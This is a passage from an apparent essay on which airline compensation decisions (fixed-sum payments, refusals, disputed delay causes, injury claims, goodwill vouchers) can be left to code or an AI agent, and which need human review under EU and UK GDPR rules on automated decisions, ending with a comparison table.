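Caetano and colleagues recommend letting people object before a decision takes effect. They describe a motorist who was fined because a camera had mistaken the text on someone's T-shirt for his number plate. He had received the photographs, so he could point out the mistake by phone before paying. The airline could tell a passenger which flight, arrival time and cause it intends to rely on, attach the evidence, and give her a week to reply, which the thirty-day limit allows. She can easily notice that the airline has the wrong flight, but she may not know whether other aircraft took off during the storm, so giving her a chance to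 object doesn't replace an audit of refusals.

### Five airline decisions

The criteria can require a human for one decision and not for another, even when the same amount is at stake. When the records show that a passenger is owed €400 and the airline has no excuse, ordinary code can calculate the sum and the agent can pay it. Refusing a passenger whose flight was two hours late is just as simple, but Article 22 may cover the refusal. In the EU, a clerk should therefore confirm it, even if they will rarely find a mistake.

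British law is less strict about this. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* explains that software may not be making its own decision when it applies a simple rule that a person set. For example, a shop's system might reject a type of payment card the shop doesn't accept. Code that rejects claims for delays under three hours is similar.

A person needs to settle any dispute about the cause of a delay, but may not need to examine each claim. If the airline's 10,000 thunderstorm claims come from 200 flights, two experienced employees could each spend two hours investigating each flight independently. This would take 800 hours, less than half the roughly 1,700 hours clerks would need to spend ten minutes on every claim. The code could then apply the employees' conclusion to everyone on the flight, and clerks could check refusals for anything particular to the passenger. Two people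 should decide separately because a mistake would affect about 50 people at once.

Injury claims fail almost every criterion for letting an AI agent decide alone, so people should keep deciding them. They involve medical evidence, large sums and sensitive health data, and the airline receives too few of them to prove that an agent is reliable. Even a generous-looking settlement can harm a passenger whose injury turns out to be worse than expected.

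A goodwill voucher for a cold meal also requires judgement, since no rule sets the amount. But the passenger has no right to the voucher, and the airline can limit its losses with a cap. The agent must not offer the voucher in place of money the passenger is owed.

| Decision | Reversibility | Severity of an error | Judgement needed | Legal duty to involve a person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
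| Fixed-sum payment | High, if the airline absorbs overpayments | Up to €600, mostly for the airline | None | None if the airline pays in full | Automate with ordinary code, a cap and audits |
| Fixed-sum refusal | High if the passenger appeals, low if she gives up | Up to €600 for the passenger | Very little | Possible under Article 22, looser in Britain | A clerk confirms in the EU; code can refuse in Britain, with an appeal |
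| Disputed cause of delay | High if the passenger appeals, low if she gives up | Up to €600 each, often for a whole flight | Considerable | Likely enough under Article 22 to assume it applies | People decide the cause, once per flight; the agent gathers the evidence |
| Injury claim | Low once the passenger has settled | Possibly more than €100,000, and lost medical care | Very high | Likely under Article 22, with stricter limits for health data | A person decides; the agent only organises the file |
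| Goodwill voucher | High | A few euros for the airline | Some | None | Automate with a cap and a limit per customer |
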